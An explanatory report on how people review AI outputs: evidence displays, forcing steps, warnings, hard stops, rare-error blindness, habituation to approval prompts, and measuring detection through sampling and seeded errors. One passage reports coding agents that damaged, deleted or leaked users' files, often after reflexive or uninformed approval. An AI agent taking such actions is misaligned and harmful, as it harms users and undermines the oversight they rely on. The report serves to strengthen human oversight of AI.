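In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate version for AI answers to scientific questions. When a reader clicks a sentence, the software splits it into claims and lists excerpts that support or contradict each one. Another click opens the source at the highlighted passage. Fifteen graduate and medical students each reviewed one claim with this tool and another with a program that answered questions about the same papers. They had ten minutes to review each claim, then rewrote it from memory to reflect the evidence.

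With the new tool, participants opened an excerpt in its source a median of 20 times. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used rated their rewritten claims 4.00 overall on average, compared with 2.87 for the other program, and judged the claims more faithful to the evidence. However, the researchers had told participants to review the evidence, so the 20 openings don't show what a hurried reviewer would do. They also tested all the features together, so the results don't show whether the excerpts, the sorting or the highlighted passages made the difference. The prototype was too slow for ordinary use, and the researchers had to find some of the sources by hand.

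The DeepMind results also suggest showing reviewers the evidence without the machine's verdict, at least at first. A payment screen could display the invoice, the order and the receipt, and reveal the proposed amount only after the reviewer has looked at them. Reviewers would probably be less accurate when the machine is right. On the sentences the machine got right, the DeepMind raters reached 86% accuracy with the reasoning and verdict but 79.3% with the evidence alone. An organisation may accept this if it wants reviewers to catch the machine's mistakes, but may not if it mostly wants to avoid needless rejections. The raters who saw only evidence never learned the verdict, so their results don't show what happens when a screen reveals it later. They also didn't have to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, which is a separate technique.

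### When a highlighted passage misleads

The objection to showing reviewers a passage is that software has to choose it, and can choose one that is out of date. In the earlier lease example, a genuine rent clause on page 3 matched the software's outdated figure, so the reviewer had little reason to look for the amendment on page 37.

An experiment by Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, supports part of this objection. They asked 63 students to decide whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with at most two minutes for each. Half the answers were wrong. Some students saw plain answers, while others saw the same answers with key facts highlighted in colour in both the question and the answer, so that they could trace each fact back to the question.

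| | Plain answers | Highlighted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Students' accuracy when the AI was right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Students' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

The highlights made students faster and more likely to believe the answer, whether or not it was right. Because half the answers were wrong, this made them less accurate overall. When errors are rare, the same change can look like an improvement. Suppose reviewers with these accuracy rates checked 10,000 answers, of which 100 were wrong. Highlighting would reduce rejections of correct answers from about 2,100 to 1,540, which would raise overall accuracy. But reviewers would also accept about 45 wrong answers instead of 28, and a manager who tracked only speed and overall accuracy would miss that increase.

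The students had the whole question in front of them, so the experiment doesn't test whether highlighting one page stops people from reading another. The evidence for that effect is weaker. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights fallacies in online text, and one person who tried it said readers might assume the unhighlighted text was fine. To reduce this risk, the researchers proposed showing fewer highlights and delaying them, but they did not measure how often readers made that assumption.

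Genuine passages can also mislead people who do read them. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) analysed cases in which users misjudged a system's answers. In 60% to 65% of these mistakes, the answer and its supporting text seemed plausible but did not address the question. In another 30% to 35%, the passage shared words with the question, which misled both the system and the user. One passage contained the right answer, 15 teams, but a nearby sentence that mentioned 30 misled many users. The lease could mislead a reviewer in the same way, because a clause headed "Rent" looks like the answer to a question about rent.

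Designers can reduce the risk by also showing contrary material. In the study of scientific claims, seven of the 15 participants used the filter for excerpts that directly contradicted the claim, and one said the tool made it easier to see both sides. But the software looked for those excerpts only in the sources the AI answer had cited. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that if the AI chose its sources unevenly, the evidence shown will be uneven too.

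For the lease, a screen could list every passage that mentions rent or amends an earlier clause, and keep the full document one click away. Reading the list takes longer than checking a single quotation, so the reviewer is more likely to skip it. The list should also come from a separate search, because a program that missed page 37 when it extracted the rent may well miss it again when it selects passages.

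## Does forcing reviewers to do more work improve their decisions?

An organisation can demand more of a reviewer by making her wait, having her record her own answer before she sees the machine's, asking her for reasons, or requiring her to type the right value whenever she rejects the proposed one. In experiments, waiting and answering first have helped people resist wrong suggestions, though with some drawbacks. Having to type a correction made people accept more wrong values.

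### Waiting, or answering first

A "cognitive forcing function" is psychologists' term for a step at the moment of decision that is meant to stop a person from relying on a quick impression. Doctors used such steps before AI, for instance by pausing before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three cognitive forcing functions on 199 American online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so its suggestions were wrong.

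Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others either waited 30 seconds for it, made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the suggestion, or saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Another group had no AI.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
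| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

With a forcing step, people were more than three times as likely to choose correctly when the AI was wrong about a meal. They still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Results did not differ significantly among the three forcing steps, so the experiment doesn't show which is best.

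Forcing did not raise accuracy over all the meals, probably because people also resisted some good suggestions. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, about 72% of people chose correctly if they saw its suggestion at once, and about 67% if they faced a forcing step. This gap comes from rounded figures and may be chance. If it is real, and both kinds of mistake cost the same, forcing pays only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time:

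0.19 × error rate = 0.05 × (1 − error rate), so error rate ≈ 21%

If the software is wrong in only 1% of cases, missing an error would have to be about 26 times as bad as changing a right answer to a wrong one.

Participants rated the systems with a forcing step as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, although those differences could be due to chance. But participants who rated the AI higher on trust and preference tended to do worse when it was wrong. An organisation that lets its reviewers vote on a screen design could therefore end up with one that leads them to catch fewer errors.

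The benefit was also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much each participant enjoyed demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped high and low scorers about equally to find the right ingredient to remove. But only high scorers became significantly more likely to choose both the right ingredient and the right replacement, which they did 11% of the time instead of 2%.

Participants waited 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared, so they could use the time to form their own view. A timer that disables the approve button usually runs while the proposal is already on the screen, so this experiment doesn't show that such a timer works. The photograph was also all that participants had to review, whereas a reviewer with an invoice to check can wait out the timer without opening it and so have no basis for a view.

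Answering first may also make reviewers stick to their own mistakes. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. This suggests that some accountants could stick to their mistakes too under the procedure in which they write down an estimate before seeing AI advice. The risk is probably smaller with blind re-entry of an invoice amount, because a clerk whose figure differs from the software's can check the invoice again to see which is right.

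### Questions about the AI's plan

Reviewers have much more to assess in a long AI draft than in a single suggestion. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or reorganising the minutes of a city council meeting. For each task, an AI tool presented a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted flaw, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

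Before giving final feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who clicked "Proceed". According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance". It did rank first, but the results do not establish that asking it is better than asking nothing.

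A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, gave the opposite result. The odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question (odds ratio 0.45). In this analysis, people were also more accurate on the flawed drafts, although the raw figures show they were less accurate. Both reversals would make sense if the researchers had accidentally swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback, in which case the adjusted result would favour the assumptions question. Until somebody resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for either conclusion.

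The comparison group also did more than most reviewers do. Everyone rated the draft twice and wrote feedback on it, and good feedback could earn a bonus. Extra questions might make more difference to someone who would otherwise approve a draft with one click. As in the meal experiment, participants' opinions were a poor guide to what helped, since they found the "what if" question more helpful than the assumptions question.

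### Warnings and reasons

Many organisations take the easier step of reminding reviewers that the software makes mistakes or that they will have to answer for the decision. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested both reminders on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who acted as recruiters. A dashboard scored ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants chose the best five for each. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise.

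One group received only basic instructions. The researchers warned a second group that similar systems make errors and that checking all the relevant information was essential. They told a third group that the GDPR required participants to verify the dashboard's assessment, that participants were responsible for the decision, and that participants would answer questions about their reasons afterwards.

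The warning led to somewhat more checking. For the first job, the warned participants opened an average of 15 pages of detail about applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with eight in the basic group. But they did not choose significantly better applicants. Both groups picked more than four of the five suitable people on average, which left little room for improvement. For the second job, the warned participants checked significantly more only of the transcripts of interviews with a chatbot, but the dashboard's errors were visible only in the applicants' professional backgrounds. The warned participants nevertheless rated their own decisions more highly than the basic group did.

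In Kupfer and colleagues' study, telling people that they were responsible and would have to explain themselves had no significant effect on how much they checked or whom they chose. But Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had earlier found that accountability for accuracy reduced errors in a simulated flight task. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them, which would weaken the effect of telling them so. Their study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

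Participants who opened more of the applicants' background pages chose better, with correlations of about 0.4. Checking may have improved their choices, or conscientious people may both check more and choose better. A general warning did not reliably get people to open the pages where they could have found the errors.

### Typing the right value

In the largest experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 US residents to check greenhouse gas figures against ten tables from company reports. The screen showed a value for a particular year and category of emissions, "according to the AI", with the table below it, and participants marked the value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had set the values themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that real AI systems make.

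Half the participants could reject a value with a click, while the other half also had to type the correct value. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

People who had to type a correction rejected fewer values. They accepted more wrong values, as one would expect if they were avoiding work, but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.028) but disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The abstract of the journal version by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) also reports that the typing requirement led people to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong values, but it does not mention the small gain in accuracy.

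An invented example shows how accuracy can rise while more errors get through. Suppose the typing requirement makes people accept 2 percentage points more of the wrong values and needlessly reject 7 points fewer of the right ones. Over seven tables with four wrong values, accuracy rises by about two points:

(3 × 7 − 4 × 2) ÷ 7 ≈ 1.9

In a queue of 10,000 payments with 100 errors, the same changes would lead reviewers to approve two more wrong payments and reject 693 fewer correct ones. The organisation would be worse off only if a missed error does more harm than about 350 needless rejections.

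Having to type a better value may also make reviewers less likely to reject a figure on a vague suspicion. Someone who suspects a figure is wrong but can't find a better one in the table has a reason to accept it. For one table, only 21% of participants recognised that the AI's value was right, because doing so required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. The requirement could discourage such wrong rejections, although Beck and colleagues did not test that explanation.

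The type of error made much more difference than the typing requirement.

| What was wrong with the value | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number, such as two swapped digits | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

Participants could read the rules in the instructions and at the bottom of every screen. But they also had to understand the rules and apply them to an unfamiliar table, which typing would not have taught them to do. The nurses in Toronto showed the same pattern.

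Lack of motivation did not seem to be the main obstacle. The researchers offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was small and most people could not expect to win it. Seeing three wrong values at the start did not make people noticeably more vigilant later. Time spent was barely correlated with accuracy (below 0.04), although slower participants did somewhat better in the adjusted analysis, so viewing time is at best a weak sign of a good check.

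Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their accuracy better than anything else the researchers measured. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. That improves accuracy in a test where most values are wrong, but where errors are rare, sceptics might well be less accurate than colleagues who trust AI. The result is therefore a poor reason to choose reviewers who dislike AI.

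### When only disagreement takes effort

The typing requirement, like a rule that asks for written reasons only when a reviewer rejects a decision, makes disagreeing take more work than agreeing. This rewards agreement even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a reviewer handles 60 cases a day and must spend five minutes explaining each rejection. If she rejects six, she spends half an hour writing explanations that a colleague who approves everything doesn't have to write. If their manager counts completed cases, the colleague also looks more productive.

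A British Home Office tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) recommends cases for immigration enforcement. The Guardian reported in November 2024, using documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation. They could accept one without giving a reason, by clicking a button and confirming that they had updated the case on other systems. The Home Office said that the tool followed fixed rules and that caseworkers reviewed every recommendation individually. Nobody outside can tell whether the extra work changed any decisions without figures on how often officials reject recommendations and how often they should.

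Organisations can have good reason to require staff to explain why they override the software. The explanations help them improve the software and notice staff who override it unfairly. But the British data protection regulator wants a record of the thinking behind approvals as well as overrides, and a designer who requires explanations only for overrides adds work only when reviewers disagree with the software.

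Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge whether a value is right and another supply the correction. The first reviewer then does the same amount of work whether she accepts or rejects the value. But the organisation still pays for the correction, and a reviewer who can pass the work to a colleague may reject too freely. Blind re-entry also reduces the difference in effort, because the reviewer types the value before seeing the software's. If the two values match, she avoids only the second look that a mismatch requires.

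It isn't always right to make approving and rejecting a claim take equal effort. It is reasonable to ask a reviewer to identify the document that justifies a rejection if a needless one would leave a family without benefits for three weeks. Approvals should then require something comparable, such as identifying the document that supports the payment.

### Hard stops

Software can go further and block the action. Hospitals use these "hard stops" when a doctor orders a dangerous combination of drugs. The usual roles are reversed, since the doctor makes the proposal and the software checks it, but the work again falls on the person who disagrees with the software.

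At two Philadelphia hospitals, Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert for patients prescribed both warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to an alert that nearly always blocked the order or to the hospitals' usual practice. In the alert group, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57% of cases (111 of 194), compared with 14% (20 of 148) in the usual-practice group.

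The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. The trial measured what clinicians ordered, so it doesn't show how many patients the block saved from bleeding, and that benefit may have outweighed the delays. But a rule based only on the two drugs could not identify patients who needed both despite the risk.

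In another trial that year, on warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers, Strom's group tested a milder alert that clinicians had to answer before they could continue. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of these alerts and 28% of ordinary warnings, a difference that could be chance. Apparently they could answer the alert without reconsidering the prescription, much as a reviewer can accept an attestation without reading the lease.

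For payments, a hard stop makes most sense when the rule it enforces has few legitimate exceptions and waiting does little damage, such as when a supplier's bank details have changed and nobody has called to confirm them. Where delay can hurt someone, the organisation also needs a person who can lift the block quickly and has enough information to decide whether to lift it.

### When corrections make the answer worse

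All these methods assume a more engaged reviewer will improve on the machine's answer. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, an Oxford Law Blogs summary by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova of their own experiment, describes a case where people's changes made the answers worse. In 2021, they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to use short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could take an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The two estimates were almost identical for each profile, and the students knew both sources were equally accurate on average.

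Students chose to use the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimates unchanged. Letting them adjust the estimates raised that share by seven percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and tended to change them by less when they did, even though a human check should be most useful against large errors.

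The students had little chance of doing better. A profile might suggest that someone was good at maths, but it did not include the person's test score, so the students could not tell which estimates were far off. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that the result could differ with less reliable software, more expert reviewers, or reviewers who can examine the information behind a recommendation.

When reviewers can't check a prediction against a record, an organisation could ask them to check the inputs instead of adjusting the result. For example, a recruiter who finds that the software missed an applicant's degree can correct the error and run the score again. She then changes the score only for a reason that someone else can verify, not because she feels it should be higher.

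## How do volume and rare errors affect review, and how can its quality be measured?

In most experiments on AI advice, at least a fifth of the AI's answers were wrong. Errors in a payment queue may be much rarer, and the clerk may have hundreds of payments to finish by the end of the day. Both conditions make it harder for her to catch errors and for her manager to measure how many she catches.

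### Why people miss rare errors

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) with an artificial baggage-screening task, in which volunteers looked for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. When half the pictures contained a tool, volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

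People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each picture and answer "absent" faster. They also demand more evidence before they say they have found a target, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a clerk has a vague suspicion about 80% of wrong payments and 5% of right ones. How often that suspicion is correct depends heavily on how common errors are:

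Half of payments wrong: (0.80 × 0.50) ÷ (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.50) ≈ 94%

One payment in 100 wrong: (0.80 × 0.01) ÷ (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 14%

In the second case, about six out of seven of her suspicions are wrong, so she has good reason to start ignoring them, and she then misses the errors she would have found by checking.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly towards answering "absent" (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to find larger shifts, a possible sign that journals favoured striking results. In most of the experiments, targets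 appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, so the results provide little evidence about software that makes one mistake in 1,000.

The shift was larger when researchers told people after every answer whether it was right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. A payment clerk seldom gets such feedback, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect on her.

Three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted mammograms with known outcomes into a clinic's ordinary work. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, compared with 12% in a test where half the mammograms showed cancer.

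The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. Slowing responses didn't work, which is another reason to doubt that a minimum viewing time helps by itself.

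None of these experiments tested payment review. The effect is probably weaker when a clerk knows which two numbers to compare than when an error could be anywhere in a 40-page lease.

Long stretches of work add to the problem. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study of airport checkpoint staff under a high workload. The share of threats they detected dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift continued.

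### Approval requests that people stop reading

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. A habituated user may no longer read the requests she approves, whereas a clerk affected by the low-prevalence effect still looks for errors but misses more of them. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues showed people permission warnings as they installed phone apps over three weeks. People heeded the warnings less over time, though the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

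AI coding agents have made this a daily problem for programmers. These agents carry out a task by running commands and changing files on the user's computer, and many of them ask for permission before they act. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or that had weaknesses which could lead to this. User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without individual approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not give the user enough information to judge it. (Some reports had both problems.)

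A typical request shows the command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains, so a user can read every word of the request and still approve something harmful. Like the lawyer at Pressler and Pressler, the user doesn't have the record that could expose the error.

People post such reports when something has gone wrong, so the 105 cases don't show how often approval fails, but they suggest that more approval requests would not help. Zhong and colleagues instead built a system that holds back an agent's changes until users have seen which files it altered, and interrupts them mainly when the agent tries to open something sensitive. On 112 routine tasks, the system required fewer user decisions without reducing the agent's success rate. This result doesn't show whether people would carefully review a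 long list of altered files.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were describing their own conduct. One interviewee who read each request said doing so was exhausting.

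Most respondents (76.6%) said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it works only if reviewers can tell from the request that the action is risky.

Setting rules in advance may not work better than constantly asking people for approval. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote beforehand blocked fewer unwanted actions than individual approval of each action did. Individual approval had limited success too, since a person had explicitly approved most of the unwanted actions that went ahead.

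### A company with too much code to review

At software companies, a colleague commonly reviews each code change before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double completed changes per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

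The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human-written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI software rose from about 19% to 84%.

The next table converts these percentages into numbers of changes, assuming they start from about the same date as the growth in volume.

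| For every 100 changes at the start | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| At least one human review | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Reviews with a comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. This fits the study's finding that the median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month while approving twice as many without a comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed feedback, and most of the extra changes were approved without a comment or left to software. An approval without a comment can still follow a careful reading, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write.

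The fall was partly a management decision, because late in the period the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers being careless with AI's work also does not fully explain it. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they received slightly more comments.

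He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature soon after completing an AI-written change. But these measures can miss security flaws, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain, so reviewing less may have done little harm, or the company may not have found the damage yet.

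Public software projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of changes without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect who submits AI-assisted changes more than how reviewers treat AI's work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research that found many AI-written changes received no review. It also cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Both findings can be true if reviewers skip some AI-written changes and spend longer on the rest.

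### What ordinary records can reveal

To measure the detection rate, managers have to count the errors reviewers missed, but their records usually contain only the errors reviewers caught. Managers therefore often rely on figures that are easier to collect.

Approval time is most useful when it is very short, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A long time is weak evidence of care. Beck and colleagues found that time spent was almost unrelated to accuracy, and the recorded time may include breaks. At the software company, AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion, but the records don't show how much of that time anyone spent reading. A manager can time some careful checks of each document type and investigate approvals that take far less time.

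The rejection rate is harder to interpret because it combines the software's accuracy with the reviewers' performance:

Rejection rate = (share wrong × detection rate) + (share right × overcorrection rate)

Three very different invented departments could all report a rate of 2%.

| | Outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful reviewers | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
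| Poor software, little checking | 10% | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| Very accurate software, confused reviewers | 0.5% | 20% | 1.9% | 2% |

Salerno and colleagues cite a finding that users approve 93% of permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This figure is ambiguous in the same way. If 7% of the requests were bad, users might have caught every one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a bank's claim about how much a person controls an AI agent should fail if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". This is a good principle, but a high approval rate alone can't establish that people accepted requests reflexively. The bank would also need to know how quickly people approved or how many bad actions they let through.

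Comparisons between reviewers are more informative if the organisation assigns items at random. If one clerk then rejects 0.2% of several thousand payments while her colleagues reject 2%, differences between the payments are unlikely to explain the gap. She may be missing errors, or her colleagues may be rejecting correct payments, and someone has to check the payments to find out.

When software drafts a document, counting the edits that change a fact and checking those facts against the record is more useful than counting all edits. Any edit shows that the reviewer engaged with the text, but she can change "commence" to "begin" and leave the wrong rent in place, and a reviewer who makes no edits may have checked every figure. The changed facts need checking because edits can also make a correct draft wrong, as the Zurich students' adjustments made good estimates worse.

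A log of opened records is better evidence that a reviewer skipped a comparison than that she made one, because she can open a record without comparing it with the output. If a record is available only through the logged system and she never opened it, she did not make the comparison. The log is most useful when it identifies each document opened, because it can then show that a clerk never opens the earlier payments she would need to find a duplicate.

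### Doing a sample again

Re-performance, which auditors use to test a company's reviews, can also find errors that reviewers missed. A colleague redoes a random sample of approved outputs, ideally without seeing the original answers. This method's main weakness is that missed errors are rare, so a sample contains few of them.

Suppose reviewers reject 100 of 10,000 payments. A colleague re-examines all 100 and finds that 60 were wrong, so the other 40 were overcorrections. She also redoes 990 of the 9,900 approved payments and finds four errors, which suggests about 40 in all:

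Estimated detection rate = 60 ÷ (60 + 40) = 60%

But at the usual 95% confidence level, a sample with four errors is consistent with about 11 to 102 errors among the approved payments, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 37% to 85%. If each payment takes five minutes to redo, the check takes about 90 hours and gives a very imprecise estimate of the detection rate. It does show roughly how many wrong payments the organisation is making, which may matter more to the organisation. The colleague can also make mistakes, especially on errors that would mislead any careful reader.

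The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 for EU institutions, suggests sampling and analysing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable decisions. A sample of rejections alone would reveal overcorrections but no missed errors. Reading the logs counts as re-performance only if someone also goes back to the records.

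The checklist also covers reviewers' working conditions. Reviewers should have a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while overseeing the system. Organisations should rotate them between tasks to prevent habituation, and periodically test how well they decide without the software. They should also insert anomalies into the work and record how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. Managers should regularly receive figures such as the error detection rate and the override rate.

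These recommendations address most of the problems above, but the EDPS sets neither a maximum workload nor a minimum detection rate. An institution could set a limit of 1,000 cases a day and still tick the box for having a workload limit. The EDPS says the checklist is for self-assessment, not for formally assessing compliance. It also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be in use until it is fixed.

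### False weapons in real bags

A seeded error is a mistake that an organisation places in the review queue to see whether reviewers catch it. Because the organisation knows where these mistakes are, it can calculate a detection rate directly. Airports have the most experience with this. Their scanners occasionally add the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to press a button if she sees a threat. The screen then shows whether the threat was an added image, and if it was, she examines the bag again without it.

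*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport ran these tests by adding false threats to the X-ray images of 2.9% of bags. The study compared the results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of those items.

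Screeners who detected more false images also did better in the covert tests. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's score, the odds of finding the real item were nearly 50% higher, after the researchers adjusted for the item's type and difficulty. This is good evidence that seeded errors measure real detection ability, although it comes from a single airport.

However, screeners detected a larger share of false images than of real items. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which screeners judged about a third of the false images at an airport unrealistic. Screeners may also come to recognise images they have seen before. The average score rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity.

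Comparing individual screeners also took many test images. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. This was enough for a first indication, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. In the last half-year, most screeners scored highly and were harder to tell apart, so a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images per screener. More than four fifths of the staff had not seen that many.

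Seeded errors may also improve detection, because they make errors less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for letters in a task that included extra trials with known targets. In an experiment with two possible targets, students' detection of ordinary targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. But when the extra trials in another experiment contained only one of the two targets, students got no better at finding the other. Clerks who regularly see seeded invoices with swapped digits may therefore get better at noticing swapped digits but no better at noticing duplicates.

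Seeding known errors does not necessarily improve detection more than adding a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

### What 45 out of 60 means

Suppose an organisation places 60 wrong payments among a month's 10,000 real ones, and its reviewers catch 45. The detection rate is 45 ÷ 60 = 75%. A different 60 errors would have given a somewhat different result, and the Wilson interval is a common way to express that uncertainty. If p is the share caught, n is the number of seeds and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

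[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n) ≈ 63% to 84%

The organisation can reasonably conclude that its reviewers miss a substantial share of errors like these, but it can't tell whether they have improved since a month when they caught 42. It knows even less about individuals. If ten reviewers each received six seeded errors, the interval for one who caught three would be 19% to 81%, which is far too wide to justify disciplining that reviewer.

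The interval takes account of chance but not of how realistic the seeds were. Suppose 20 of the 60 looked artificial, perhaps because they came from suppliers nobody had heard of, and reviewers caught 19 of them. They then caught only 26 of the 40 realistic ones:

19 ÷ 20 = 95%, but 26 ÷ 40 = 65%

The overall figure of 75% overstates how well reviewers catch errors that look like ordinary payments. Planting more test errors of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval but not correct the overestimate.

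Reviewers' scores also depend on which kinds of errors are seeded. If most seeds are swapped digits and most real errors are missed contract amendments, reviewers can score well while missing most real errors. An organisation can make its seeds more realistic by copying past errors and changing the names and amounts, but it can copy only the errors somebody discovered, which may have been the easiest to find.

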